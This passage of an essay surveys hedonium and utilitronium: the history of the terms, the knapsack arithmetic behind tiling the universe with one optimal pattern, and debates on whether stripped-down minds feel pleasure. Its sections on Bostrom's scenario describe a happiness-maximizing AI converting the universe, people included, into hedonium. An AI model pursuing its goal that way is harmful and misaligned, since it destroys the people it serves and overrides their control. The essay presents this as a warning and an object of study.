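# Hedonium and utilitronium: filling the universe with copies of one optimal pattern

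## What hedonium and utilitronium mean and where the terms come from

Hedonium is a hypothetical arrangement of matter and energy that yields the most pleasure per unit of resource. Utilitronium is the more general term, for matter arranged to yield the most of whatever a utilitarian theory counts as good, whether or not that is pleasure. Philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use the words to think about a far future in which humans or machines can rearrange matter on the scale of galaxies and have to choose what to turn it into. Some hold that the best choice would be to repeat a single optimal pattern everywhere. Others see that future as a catastrophe, or as a sign that the ethical theory behind it is wrong.

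The best-known passage on the subject is in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines far more capable than people. Bostrom imagines an AI with hedonism as its final goal. It would tile the universe with hedonium, which he defines as matter in a configuration "optimal for the generation of pleasurable experience". Tiling here means using all available resources to make copies of one pattern. The AI might first make computronium, matter in the best configuration for computing, and then use it to run digital minds in states of euphoria, leaving out any mental faculty that the pleasure does not require.

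In this context, computronium is only a means to hedonium. A planet of computronium could be used entirely for weather forecasting and contain no pleasure. If only living tissue can feel anything, hedonium would have to be some kind of living tissue.

### How usage varies

People use "utilitronium" more loosely than "hedonium". *Hedonium*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, notes that some writers treat the two words as synonyms, while others use "utilitronium" for whatever state a utilitarian regards as the ultimate bearer of value. For a preference utilitarian, who values satisfied preferences rather than pleasure as such, utilitronium would be matter arranged to satisfy preferences. *Utilitronium*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, extends the word to the goal of any agent. For an AI whose only goal is to make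 paperclips, utilitronium is paperclips. In this usage, utilitronium need not contain a mind or have any connection to utilitarianism.

The same entry also claims that for more complex values, no homogeneous arrangement of matter would be optimal. This is more a thesis than a definition, and one can dispute it, because a repeatable pattern need not be small. Someone's values might rank a whole civilization above every other use of the same resources. Copies of that civilization would then be utilitronium in the general sense, and they would look uniform at a large enough scale despite the complexity of each copy.

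"Orgasmium" is an older name for hedonium. On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, it means a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness in a constant state of supreme bliss. Bostrom's definition is broader and requires only that the arrangement be optimal. The resulting minds are simple because the AI seeks efficiency. LessWrong's editors filed their entry under "Orgasmium" before renaming it, and for a while the page redirected to "Utilitronium". A contributor objected in a forum discussion from around January 2011, drawing what is still the clearest distinction between the two terms. Utilitronium serves its creator's goals and may feel nothing, whereas orgasmium must have feelings itself.

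The word "hedonium" doesn't always imply a plan to fill the universe. The EA Forum post *illusionists should try to build hedonium* uses it for a minimally conscious substance optimized for happiness, a mind reduced to its essentials and built with as few resources as possible. The post calls for a small research team to start working out how to make some, but expressly rejects filling the universe with it.

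Dolorium, the counterpart of hedonium, is matter arranged to produce the most pain per unit of resource. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on AI and the long-run future, compared the two in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). He asked how many units of pleasure, or hedons, computing hardware could produce per joule or per computation if it were optimized only for pleasure, and how many units of pain it could produce if it were optimized only for pain. His default expectation, by symmetry, was that the two rates would be equal.

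The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) doubts that the comparison of energy efficiency means anything yet. We couldn't say whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient without knowing what one unit of each is, and it seems to him that we have much the same problem with hedons. One candidate for the unit is the just noticeable difference, roughly the smallest change in pleasure that a subject can detect. But hardware built to accumulate these differences might score higher than a person on this measure without seeming to us to enjoy itself more.

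Knutsson directs this argument at Shulman's symmetry, but it also applies to the definition of hedonium. "The most pleasure per unit of resource" identifies a particular arrangement of matter only if pleasure comes in amounts that one can add together and divide by joules. Knutsson also points out that hedonium need not be the most intense pleasure possible. A hedonistic utilitarian cares about the total, so if many mild pleasures took less energy than a few overwhelming ones with the same total, the optimal hardware would produce the mild ones.

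### Where the words come from

The aspiration to maximize pleasure is much older than the terms "hedonium" and "utilitronium". In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist F. Y. Edgeworth imagined a social science that would stand beside celestial mechanics, each based on a single maximum principle. He wrote that the movements of souls might realize "the maximum energy of pleasure", just as the particles of the material cosmos obey a maximum of energy, but he did not propose a material for producing that pleasure.

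The words "hedonium" and "utilitronium" seem to take their ending from "computronium". When someone on a mailing list asked Eugene Leitl whether he had coined that term, Leitl (1998) answered with a passage by the computer scientist Norman Margolus, who had used it for large crystalline arrays of identical computing elements and cited his own 1992 chapter where the word appeared. Margolus wanted the elements to be identical because they would be easier to design, build, test and control, and any irregularity could go into the program. Robert Bradbury (2002), who was working on designs for star-sized computers, instead envisioned semi-specialized hardware that its users would keep rebuilding as their problems changed. Hedonium is closer to Bradbury's idea, except that its hardware would always serve the same purpose.

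Bradbury also mistakenly believed that the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had invented the word on 18 May 1999, but Leitl's message dates from the previous November. Much of this vocabulary developed on mailing lists and in comment threads, so confident claims about who coined a term deserve some suspicion.

A word for a substance of pure happiness was in use by May 2003, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, was arguing with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard over whether an AI could safely learn its values from the outward signs of human happiness. In a message that Hibbard (2003) quoted, Yudkowsky replied that "euphoride" would satisfy such a goal. He did not explain the word there, but its meaning is fairly clear from the context. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), part of a series on what would make a very long future worth living, Yudkowsky imagined a limbless, eyeless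 blob on a pillow having fantastic orgasms, and judged this an unworthy use of a human-level intelligence. One reader complained in an undated comment that he kept bringing up "orgasmium" as though it ought to horrify people.

The term "utilitronium" was in use by 7 June 2010, when PeerInfinity opened a page for it on LessWrong's wiki (2010). The first version included a note that the term was absent from Wikipedia and hard to find with a search engine, but that the concept had come up in comments on the site. It also linked to "utilitronium shockwave", a phrase now associated with the British philosopher David Pearce, who discussed it in Facebook posts from 2012 and 2013 that he collected in *Social Media Pre-2014* (2013). The wiki page predates those posts, but Pearce may have used the phrase earlier elsewhere, and it is not settled who coined either term.

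Shulman's 2012 essay usually gets the credit for the term "hedonium." The EA Forum's editors credit him with it and say that he also defined "dolorium." They may well be right about the word, but the idea had already been circulating under other names for most of a decade.

### Value, maximizers and digital minds

The case for hedonium starts from hedonism about value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* gives the simplest form of this view, on which something has non-instrumental value if and only if it is an instance of pleasure, and non-instrumental disvalue if and only if it is an instance of pain. Non-instrumental value is the value a thing has apart from what it causes or prevents. On this view, friendship, knowledge and achievement matter only for the pleasure they contain or bring. Pleasure here includes states as different as ecstasy, relief and tranquility, and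 hedonists disagree about what unites them. Some think pleasure is a certain felt quality, while others think it is always directed at something, as delight in the day is directed at the day. The disagreement matters for manufacturing pleasure, because a mind with nothing to be pleased about could have pleasure on the first account but not on the second.

Hedonism alone does not determine whether a world of many slightly happy people is better than a world of a few very happy ones. Under total utilitarianism, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains a larger sum of well-being. Ten people with a well-being of 8 each have a total of 80, and a hundred people with a well-being of 1 each have a total of 100, so the second outcome is better. A utilitarian who ranked outcomes by average well-being would prefer the first. A person can accept hedonism without total utilitarianism,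 or the reverse. Someone who accepts both and asks how to get the largest sum from a limited stock of matter and energy arrives at the idea of hedonium.

A value function is a rule that assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for better. Total utilitarianism supplies one such rule, and there are endlessly many others. A maximizer is an agent that picks whichever available outcome scores highest on its value function. The standard toy example is the paperclip maximizer, which Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, gives a value function proportional to the number of paperclips and to the number of seconds each one lasts. It may be quite bad at predicting the results of its actions, but it is still a maximizer because it always prefers whichever of two actions it expects to lead to more paperclips. No number of paperclips is enough for it, and it values everything else only as a means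 to get more.

A digital mind is a mind that runs as a program on a computer. Whether such minds are possible is an open question in philosophy, but most writing about hedonium assumes they are. If so, they differ from biological minds in that anyone who could copy the program and its exact state at one moment could copy the mind. Two copies that start in the same state and receive the same inputs would go through the same steps, at least on hardware that adds no randomness. A new copy would need no gestation, childhood or education. Once someone had designed one blissful mind, making another would take only the hardware and energy to run it.

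### How far the copies could spread

Self-copying machines would extend this from software to matter. Pearce's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* describes doing this with von Neumann probes, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied self-reproducing machines. Each probe would travel to another star, mine the material there, build more probes and send them on. The rest of the material would become utilitronium. The "shockwave" is the edge of the converted region, moving outward at close to the speed of light.

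Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a probe that left today could never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Pearce describes the shockwave crossing our galaxy, then the local cluster and the local supercluster. He thinks going further looks infeasible on present physics, but adds that this may change. Other estimates put the number of galaxies that probes could still reach at nearly the speed of light much higher, at about 20 billion. If every probe built two successors, a single launch would produce more than 34 billion probes in the thirty-fifth generation, enough to send one to each of those galaxies, though the travel would still take billions of years.

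All this is remote, and Pearce concedes that it may look like a philosophical curiosity. He answers that a consistent utilitarian gives future pleasure the same weight as present pleasure, so a delay of centuries or millennia doesn't make the outcome matter less. The question also matters because whoever launches the first probes may determine with one decision what billions of galaxies contain, and a small mistake about which pattern is worth having would recur in every copy.

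### A proposal, a warning and an objection

Writers use the idea of hedonium for different purposes, and an argument against one use may not apply to the others. Some propose making it. They argue that if pleasure is the only good, more of it is always better, and hedonium is the most efficient way to produce it, then we or our successors ought to make as much as we can. Pearce spells out this implication of classical utilitarianism, though he is not a classical utilitarian and regards it as a possible threat to intelligent life.

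Writers on AI safety use the same scenario as a warning. Developers might build an AI to maximize happiness, and it might turn the universe, including us, into hedonium because that is what maximizing happiness would require. The AI in Bostrom's example works from its own definition of pleasure. If that definition is wrong, the AI could fill the galaxies with something that feels nothing, which even a convinced hedonist would consider a disaster.

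Critics of utilitarianism use hedonium as a counterexample. They argue that the theory is false because it implies that a universe of hedonium would be best, and such a universe would not be best. According to LessWrong, some people take the undesirability of hedonium to show that not everything we ultimately value reduces to happiness. The objection does not depend on AI or on whether anyone could make hedonium. If hedonium turned out to be physically impossible, the proposal would lapse and the warning would lose this example, but critics could still ask whether a world full of it would be better than ours, and utilitarians would still need to answer.

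## Why maximizing a sum on a fixed budget repeats one pattern

The proposal, the warning and the objection all rely on the prediction that an agent that wants the largest total of something good will fill its share of the universe with copies of a single pattern. Billions of galaxies would have room for every kind of good thing, but the prediction follows from simple arithmetic that applies to paperclips as well as to pleasure.

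Suppose the maximizer has a list of patterns it knows how to make. One copy of pattern i has value vᵢ and costs cᵢ units of some resource, and the maximizer has R units to spend. It chooses the number of copies of each pattern, nᵢ, to make the total value

n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + n₃v₃ + …

as large as possible, while keeping the total cost

n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + n₃c₃ + …

at or below R.

Computer scientists call this the unbounded knapsack problem. *An empirical analysis of exact algorithms for the unbounded knapsack problem* (Becker and Buriol, 2019) describes it as choosing how many copies of each item to pack into a knapsack of limited capacity to maximize their total value. "Unbounded" means that the supply of each item is unlimited, which fairly describes patterns that anyone can copy at will. Becker and Buriol call an item's value divided by its weight its efficiency, and the item with the highest efficiency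 the best item. For patterns, the corresponding ratio is value-efficiency, vᵢ/cᵢ.

### The swap

Assume for now that the maximizer can make fractions of a copy. Let e be the highest value-efficiency on the list, and take any plan that spends s units on a pattern with a lower value-efficiency, d. Those units yield s × d. Spending them on the best pattern instead would yield s × e, which would raise the total by s × (e − d). An optimal plan therefore spends nothing on less efficient patterns. It also leaves no resources idle if the best pattern has positive value, because spending them would add to the total.

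The remaining plan spends the whole budget on the best pattern, for a total of e × R. No plan can do better, because each unit of the budget yields at most e. Mathematicians call this kind of proof an exchange argument.

Suppose there is a budget of 1,000 units of resources and three patterns. A is worth 10 and uses 4 units, B is worth 100 and uses 50, and C is worth 3 and uses 1. Their value-efficiencies (value per unit used) are 2.5, 2 and 3.

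| Plan | Copies | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on C | 1,000 of C | 3,000 |
| Everything on A | 250 of A | 2,500 |
| Everything on B | 20 of B | 2,000 |
| Half on C, half on B | 500 of C, 10 of B | 2,500 |

One copy of B is worth more than 33 copies of C, but B gives the least value per unit of any pattern on the list. The maximizer can replace one B in the mixed plan with 50 copies of C, which use the same 50 units. The swap loses 100 and gains 150. Ten such swaps raise the total from 2,500 to 3,000.

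Suppose we add a pattern D, which is worth 3.03 and uses 1 unit of the budget, so its value-efficiency is 1% higher than C's. Swapping C for D raises the total for every unit of budget moved, so the maximizer puts all 1,000 units into D and none into C, for a total of 3,030. The proof depends only on the sign of the difference, so a pattern that is better by one part in a trillion would also displace its rival completely.

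Ignoring so small an edge would lose little. A world of half C and half D totals 3,015, about half a percent below the maximum. So a varied world can be nearly as good as the best one by the maximizer's own measure, if its patterns are nearly as efficient as the best pattern.

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed, with a few uses far better than the rest, much as a few people hold a large share of all wealth. On a view that adds up value in proportion to resources, a future would then lose most of its potential value unless most resources went to something very close to the best use. Leaving resources idle would also lose value. By their figure of 20 billion reachable galaxies, an ideal society that stopped at the edge of the Milky Way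 would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value, assuming that nobody else put the other galaxies to very good use.

The evidence for fat tails is only suggestive. It comes from consumer goods, global health programs and a preliminary survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. None of this measures what an advanced civilization could build. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that if you are unsure whether the distribution has a fat tail, your expected distribution has a fat tail. This argument makes fat tails harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show how heavy the tail is. In the example above, a world containing only B would still achieve two-thirds of the maximum, enough to pass their threshold of one half for a "mostly-great" future.

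### Uncertainty about the values

A maximizer that doesn't know the values can use expected values instead. Suppose there is a 10% chance that C feels nothing and is worth 0. Its expected value falls from 3 to 2.7, which is still above the 2.5 that A yields for certain. Spending everything on C gives an expected total of 2,700, with a 10% chance of getting nothing. Splitting the budget evenly between C and A guarantees at least 1,250 but lowers the expected total to 2,600. An agent that maximizes the expected sum therefore spends the entire budget on C.

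However, the maximizer would do better to test C first. If a test that used 20 units could settle whether C feels anything, the maximizer would run it, then spend the remaining 980 units on C if C feels something and on A if not. The expected total would be 2,891. Such research could involve making many different patterns for a while, but the maximizer would stop once another trial would no longer raise the expected total, and would spend the rest of the budget on whichever pattern looked best.

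### When only whole copies will do

Half a mind may have no value, so the maximizer may have to make whole copies. In that case, the most efficient pattern is not always the best one to repeat. Suppose each copy of G uses 6 units of resources and has a value of 13, while each copy of H uses 5 units and has a value of 10. G yields more value per unit, but a budget of 10 units fits only one G, for a total of 13, while two copies of H fit exactly and total 20.

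With a budget of 1,000 units, the maximizer could make 166 copies of G, worth 2,158, and have 4 units left, too few to make anything. It does better by making one fewer G and using the 10 units then left to make two copies of H. The best plan is 165 copies of G and 2 of H, worth 2,165.

The share of H shrinks as the budget grows. Six copies of H cost 30 and are worth 60, while five copies of G also cost 30 and are worth 65. The best plan therefore never has more than five copies of H, whether the budget is a thousand or a trillion. *Faster Knapsack Algorithms via Bounded Monotone Min-Plus-Convolution* (2022) contains the general version of this swap for costs in whole numbers. If the best item costs w units and some other item appears at least w times, swapping w copies of that item for copies of the best one with the same total cost loses no value.

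Computer scientists use this fact to shorten calculations. *Capacitated Dynamic Programming* (2018) shows that if no item weighs more than M, one can pack only the best item until less than M² of the capacity remains and still reach an optimal plan. In the example M is 6, so only the last 36 units require a difficult decision. *More on Change-Making and Related Problems* (2021) relies on a similar reduction. Becker and Buriol call this regularity periodicity. Past a certain capacity, an optimal plan for a larger knapsack is an optimal plan for a smaller one plus another copy of the best item.

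M² can be enormous if the patterns are planets and the unit is a joule, so a cruder bound is more useful there. A maximizer that makes only the best pattern leaves unused less than the resources needed for one more copy, so it falls short of e × R by less than the value of one copy. That shortfall hardly matters when there are billions of copies, but it matters a good deal if each copy takes up a whole cluster of galaxies and there is room for only three and a half.

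### What the result depends on

The swap argument has four premises:

- Value is additive, so the thousandth copy adds as much as the first.
- Each copy costs the same as the one before.
- The value of a copy doesn't depend on its neighbors.
- Some pattern has the highest value-efficiency.

If value isn't additive, the maximizer may choose more than one pattern. Suppose that only the first 400 copies of C are worth 3 each and later copies are worth 1. Spending everything on C then yields 1,800, while making 400 copies of C and spending the other 600 units on A yields 2,700. The maximizer switches patterns when the next unit would add more value elsewhere. On MacAskill and Christian Tarsney's Saturation View, near-duplicates likewise add less and less value.

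Some ways of giving up additivity still lead to uniformity. Suppose the value of a world rises with the total but levels off toward a ceiling. In a choice without risk, a world with a total of 3,000 still ranks above one with 2,700, so the best plan is still all C. Someone who ranks worlds by the average value per copy would choose B, which has the most valuable individual copies, and would rank one copy equal to twenty. That person has no reason to fill the universe, but any universe they did fill would be just as uniform. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill argues that almost all existing theories of how to rank populations favor such a monoculture when resources are fixed. Additivity is one of several views that lead to uniformity, but it is the one that also explains the drive to make as many copies as possible.

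The resources needed per copy can change as production grows. If the first 400 copies of C use up the easily available material and later copies take 1.5 units each, C's value-efficiency drops to 2 and the maximizer again switches to A after 400 copies. (If more intense experiences take more resources, that affects which pattern is best, not how many copies of it to make.) Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that specialization and trade could give a larger civilization more value per unit of resource, but they assume that returns become constant at large enough scales, where the universe looks much the same everywhere.

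A one-off design cost favors uniformity when the budget is large. Suppose the maximizer can already make C but must spend F units designing D before making any copies of it. With a budget of 1,000, D's 1% edge justifies the design cost only if F is below about 9.9. With a budget of a million, the limit is about 9,900. The more resources an agent controls, the smaller the improvement needed for it to redesign everything.

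The premise about neighbors is less restrictive than it looks, because one can usually treat items that interact as a single larger pattern. Suppose that an A is worth 4 more when it has a C of its own beside it. An A and a C together then use 5 units of the budget and are worth 17, or 3.4 per unit. Filling the budget with 200 such pairs gives a total value of 3,400, compared with 3,000 for C alone, so the maximizer repeats the pair.

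Moorhouse and MacAskill claim that views on which value is linear in resources are separable across space and time "at some level of granularity." They infer that there must be one most value-efficient arrangement, which the best possible future would repeat as often as it could. This inference works if interactions have a limited reach. If the value of each part of the universe depended on every other part, the only pattern with a value of its own would be the whole universe, and there would be room for only one copy. The theorem would still hold, but it would not imply any repetition.

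There might also be no best pattern. For example, in an endless list of patterns, the first could have a value-efficiency of 2, the second 2.5, and the k-th 3 − 1/k. Each pattern is worse than the next and none reaches 3, so a strict maximizer has no best plan to pick. An agent willing to stop within a thousandth of the limit could tile with the thousandth pattern, so in practice the outcome would be much the same. The problem doesn't arise if a given stock of matter and energy allows only finitely many arrangements.

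Even then, two patterns could tie for first place. The maximizer would be indifferent to how the budget was divided between them, so it could make a mixture but would have no reason to prefer one. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider an exact tie unlikely. This is plausible for unrelated patterns, but a pattern and its mirror image would presumably use the same amount of resources and have the same value.

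### Two scarce resources

Measuring the whole budget in one unit is a further simplification. Suppose the maximizer has 300 units of matter and 300 of energy, and can't convert one into the other. Pattern X uses 2 units of matter and 1 of energy, pattern Y uses 1 of matter and 2 of energy, and each is worth 4.

If the maximizer makes only X, it runs out of matter after 150 copies, with half its energy unused, and gets a total of 600. Making only Y also yields 600, with half the matter unused. But making 100 copies of each uses up both resources and yields 800. No plan can beat that, because each copy takes 3 units of matter and energy combined, and the 600 units available are enough for only 200 copies.

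This mixture is more stable than anything with a single resource. A 1% improvement in X would not change the mixture. The maximizer would do better by dropping Y only if X were worth more than 8, over twice as much as Y.

The number of patterns still stays small. By a standard result about linear problems, a maximizer with two scarce resources never needs more than two patterns, and one with ten never needs more than ten (again ignoring the requirement that copies be whole). The economist George Stigler found something similar in the 1940s when he looked for the cheapest diet that would meet nine nutritional requirements. From 77 foods, he ended up with five: wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. MacAskill's statement of the monoculture problem allows for such cases, since it refers to replicas of "a small number of beings".

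The maximizer makes both X and Y only because each uses what the other leaves over. It attaches no value to having both, and would abandon the combination for any higher total. Suppose it discovers a pattern Z that uses 1 unit of matter and 1 of energy and is worth 3. A copy of Z is worth less than a copy of X or Y, but 300 copies fit within the budget, for a total of 900, so the maximizer makes only Z.

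Being able to convert matter into energy and back, unit for unit, would have a similar effect. The two budgets would merge into a single budget of 600 units, each copy of X or Y would use 3 units, and the maximizer would again make only the more valuable pattern, however small the difference. If X were worth 4.04, the maximizer would make 200 copies of X and none of Y, for a total value of 808.

### How large a pattern can be

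Value-efficiency is a ratio, so it can be the same for a planet and a grain of sand. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the most efficient arrangement could be as large as a planet that lasts for an epoch, or as small as a short, simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

Suppose a civilization uses a billion units of resources and has a value of 3.03 billion. Its value-efficiency is the same as D's and 1% higher than C's. If it were the best pattern available, a maximizer with a trillion units would build a thousand copies of it. Each copy might contain forests, rival schools of music and millions of people with little in common, so its inhabitants wouldn't notice the repetition unless they visited another copy.

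However, the swap argument also applies inside a pattern. The civilization's overall ratio of 3.03 could come from half of its resources yielding 4 per unit and the other half yielding 2.06. If the better half could function just as well alone, the maximizer would discard the rest and make copies of only the better half, at 4 per unit. It would keep the whole only if the better half depended on the other, perhaps because its concert halls would stand empty without the other half's farms and schools. A large pattern can therefore be the best one only if no part of it would be more efficient on its own than the whole.

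For a hedonist maximizing total pleasure on a fixed budget, anything in a civilization, including its forests and music schools, wastes resources unless it contains pleasure or helps produce more of it from the same resources. For someone who also values friendship for its own sake, the smallest pattern worth repeating might have to include at least two people, because a friendship can't be divided into separate friends.

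## What the most efficient pattern would be made of

Bostrom describes four ways an AI that wanted only pleasure might save resources on each mind. It could run only the reward circuitry and leave out memory, sensory perception, executive function and language. It could simulate the mind coarsely, without the lower-level workings of the neurons. It could store the results of common computations in a lookup table instead of repeating them. Or it could have many minds share most of their machinery.

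Bostrom's AI accepts any shortcut that preserves pleasure "according to its definition of pleasure." Whether real pleasure would survive depends on what pleasure is and what it takes to be conscious, and neither question has an agreed answer.

### What a mind could do without

Language seems the easiest faculty to leave out, since most people think dogs and infants enjoy things without it. Perception may also be unnecessary. People enjoy dreams with their eyes shut, although those dreams draw on things they have seen before.

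Memory is harder to remove. Some psychologists link good feelings to things turning out better than expected, and a mind without memory would have no expectations. Other theorists hold that a sensation is pleasant because its subject wants to be having it. On that view, the AI would have to keep the machinery needed to want something. If pleasure is simply a felt quality, the reward circuitry might be enough, provided it produces that quality by itself.

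Isolated reward circuitry might not be conscious. According to global workspace theory, a leading account of consciousness, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, including those for memory, planning and speech. Isolated reward circuitry would have no such systems to broadcast to, so on this theory it could work as unconsciously as the circuits that regulate blood pressure.

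"Reward circuitry" is also an imprecise term, because neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking. An addict, for example, can crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure. An AI that copied the wrong circuits could fill galaxies with craving rather than pleasure.

The second shortcut, coarse simulation, might replace a thousand neurons with one number for their average firing rate. If pleasure depends only on that average, the AI saves a great deal of computation without losing any pleasure. If it depends on the exact timing of the impulses, or on chemistry inside the cells, the simulation could compute the right outputs and feel nothing. (If only living tissue can feel, a finer simulation wouldn't help either.) Checking that a coarse model of a whole person still talked and acted like that person wouldn't show that it felt pleasure, because a model that reproduces everything the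 person says will also reproduce their reports of enjoyment, whether or not it enjoys anything. Once the AI has removed language, the pattern can't report enjoyment at all.

Lookup tables save work only when the same small computation recurs many times. A table for a circuit with 30 binary inputs needs about a billion entries, and each further input doubles the number, so nobody could replace an ordinary human mind this way. Hedonium might be an exception, because a mind that repeated the same second of bliss would also repeat all its computations. A table could then hold the whole sequence, and the machine would only read out stored states.

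Many functionalists, who think a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, would deny that such a recording feels anything, because its state at one moment no longer brings about the next. They would be much less worried about a mind that looks up a few routine steps in tables and computes the rest. It is unclear where between these two cases the pleasure would stop.

Blissful minds might need fewer resources if they shared machinery. Suppose one mind uses 100 units of resources, 90 of them for parts that other minds could use at the same time. Ten separate minds would use 1,000 units, while ten that shared those parts would use only 190. Sharing is more efficient if each mind's own 10 units are enough to give it a pleasure of its own. If the pleasure arises entirely in the shared 90, the AI may have produced only one pleasure rather than ten. Counting the minds in such an arrangement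 raises many of the same problems as counting identical copies.

### Whether a stripped-down state still means anything

In *Hedonium's semantic problem* (2015), Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford, objects to stripping a mind down too far. He starts with the crudest hedonium he can think of, a program that repeats that it has ultimate happiness while a variable named "My_happiness" keeps rising or stays at some maximum. The program's happiness is only a label. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering," the same program would announce extreme misery, although nothing inside it had changed.

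Armstrong wants a mind's symbols to be grounded, meaning that they correspond to something beyond themselves. He suggests several signs of grounding. The mind should be able to make passable predictions, even if only that a battle will probably involve deaths. The relations among its symbols should be rich enough to allow only one sensible interpretation. Each of its concepts should also behave as that concept normally does, preferably in ways that no programmer explicitly wrote in.

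If someone relabeled "memory" as "spatula" throughout the program, an outside analyst should still have to conclude that "spatula" meant memory. For that, the program must form, retrieve and use memories every time it runs. Pointing to a memory module stored elsewhere isn't enough, because someone could change the module's contents, and so the pointer's meaning, without touching the program. If Armstrong is right, an AI couldn't leave memory out of a pleasure that involves remembering, or replace the remembering with a reference to a table.

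Expectations are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and they change in response to surprises. If the AI runs one fixed moment of hopeful bliss trillions of times, the hope is either right every time or wrong every time, and Armstrong thinks it then stops being an expectation. He has a similar worry about a mind whose identity depends on being able to explore. In a universe full of copies there would be nowhere to go, so replacing "could explore" with "couldn't explore" in the program would change its meaning but not how it ran.

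He concludes that genuine hedonium would have to be larger than people tend to imagine, and might need choices, interactions and some variety. He would probably not object to a vast number of such agents, made as happy as possible, but he doubts that "hedonium" is the best word for them.

The argument works best for pleasures that are about something, such as pride in a finished book or nostalgia for a childhood home. It is weaker for pleasures like warmth. A newborn presumably enjoys milk without having a concept of happiness that could be relabeled. Someone who thinks pleasure is a felt quality would say that the crude program lacks the feeling, and that grounding its symbols better wouldn't necessarily produce it.

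A person with electrodes in the reward centers of their brain is a harder case for Armstrong. Their brain is complex enough and the pleasure might well be real, yet they could spend years doing nothing but feeling it. Armstrong could reply that a brain that never again uses its memory or language has effectively lost them, but even if so, it doesn't follow that the pleasure is gone too.

Even if every pleasure needs grounding, this only sets a minimum size for the pattern. A maximizer would look for the mind that needed the fewest resources to meet Armstrong's conditions and copy it as many times as it could, unless the conditions ruled out exact copies.

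### Pleasure per joule

An AI choosing between these designs would need to measure what each one produces. Shulman's measure was hedons per joule or per computation. He called the best achievable rate H for pleasure and D for pain, and his default guess was that H = D.

Shulman offered an evolutionary explanation for why pain might seem stronger than pleasure in our own experience. A deadly injury reduces the number of offspring an animal can expect by far more than one sexual encounter is likely to increase it, so the pain of the injury may exceed the pleasure of orgasm. That imbalance would reflect what was useful to our ancestors. Engineers who designed a mind from scratch wouldn't have to copy it, and Shulman saw nothing problematic in the idea of much more intense pleasures. He added that the symmetry between pleasure and pain seemed to hold when judged by evidence such as the choices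 agents make and the number of neuron-equivalents involved.

Knutsson (2017) asks how this evidence supports H = D. Comparing the neurons needed for equal amounts of pleasure and pain requires a unit of measurement that he says nobody has defined. He also notes that Shulman's rates leave out the cost of developing the hardware. Even if H and D were equal, machines for producing pain might be easier to design.

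Knutsson's objection seems right as far as it goes, and it applies both to Shulman and to anyone who claims that pain takes fewer resources to produce than pleasure. Symmetry is a natural guess when you know nothing that distinguishes two things, but much less so if there are reasons to think pleasure and pain differ in kind.

On some Epicurean views, the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* (2022), Magnus Vinding finds it plausible that no experience is better than a wholly undisturbed one. If so, engineers could create experiences worse than calm but none better, and calm is the most that hedonium could achieve. Many people who have felt ecstasy will find this hard to believe. Vinding replies that some people with a wide experience of bliss agree with him,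 including Roger Thisdell, a meditator who reports many such states but denies that pleasure exists "as a positive." This is testimony from a few unusual people, and others who have had similar experiences might describe them quite differently.

Ole Martin Moen's *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* offers Shulman more support. Moen argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary, much as sounds vary in loudness. This would help explain how such different experiences could fit on one scale.

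However, Shulman needs more than an ordering. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness puts diamond at 10 and corundum at 9, but the numbers only show which mineral scratches which, so they can't meaningfully be added up or divided by joules. To do such arithmetic with pleasure, we would need to know that one experience was, for example, twice as good as another. We might infer this from choices. If someone is indifferent between two minutes of one pleasure and one minute of another, perhaps the second is twice as good per minute. But a mind without memory or executive function can't make such choices, so the most efficient designs might be the hardest to measure.

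Physics gives more guidance on the energy required. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, about 27 °C, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space, the limit is a hundred times higher.

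None of this establishes how much pleasure a joule could produce. At 300 kelvin, a joule could produce at most 350,000 hedons if each took 10¹⁵ erasures, or 35 billion if each took 10¹⁰. I made up both erasure counts, and Landauer's limit gives no reason to prefer either. The limit also applies to computers that presumably feel nothing, such as one that forecasts the weather. It doesn't strictly cap the number of computations, since a computer could in principle avoid most erasures by keeping its steps reversible.

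### Intense pleasures or many mild ones

Even if pleasure comes in units, the AI still has to decide whether to concentrate them in a few ecstatic minds or spread them over many contented ones. Knutsson describes the choice as stacking hedons on top of each other or placing them side by side. For a total utilitarian, the answer depends on how fast the resources needed to produce pleasure rise with its intensity.

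In *The potatium shockwave* (2019), the economist Philip Trammell considers the case where each further increase in the intensity of pleasure takes more resources than the last. Trammell concludes that robots trying to maximize total welfare would then produce mediocre experiences rather than push every planet to the highest possible pleasure.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that a mind with welfare *u* costs *k* + *u*² units of resources. The fixed cost *k* pays for having a mind at all, and *u*² pays for making it happy. The cost of each unit of welfare is then

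(*k* + *u*²)/*u* = *k*/*u* + *u*.

The first term falls as the mind gets happier, because the fixed cost is spread over more welfare. The second term rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when *u* is the square root of *k*. Here is what various plans would achieve with 10,000 units of resources:

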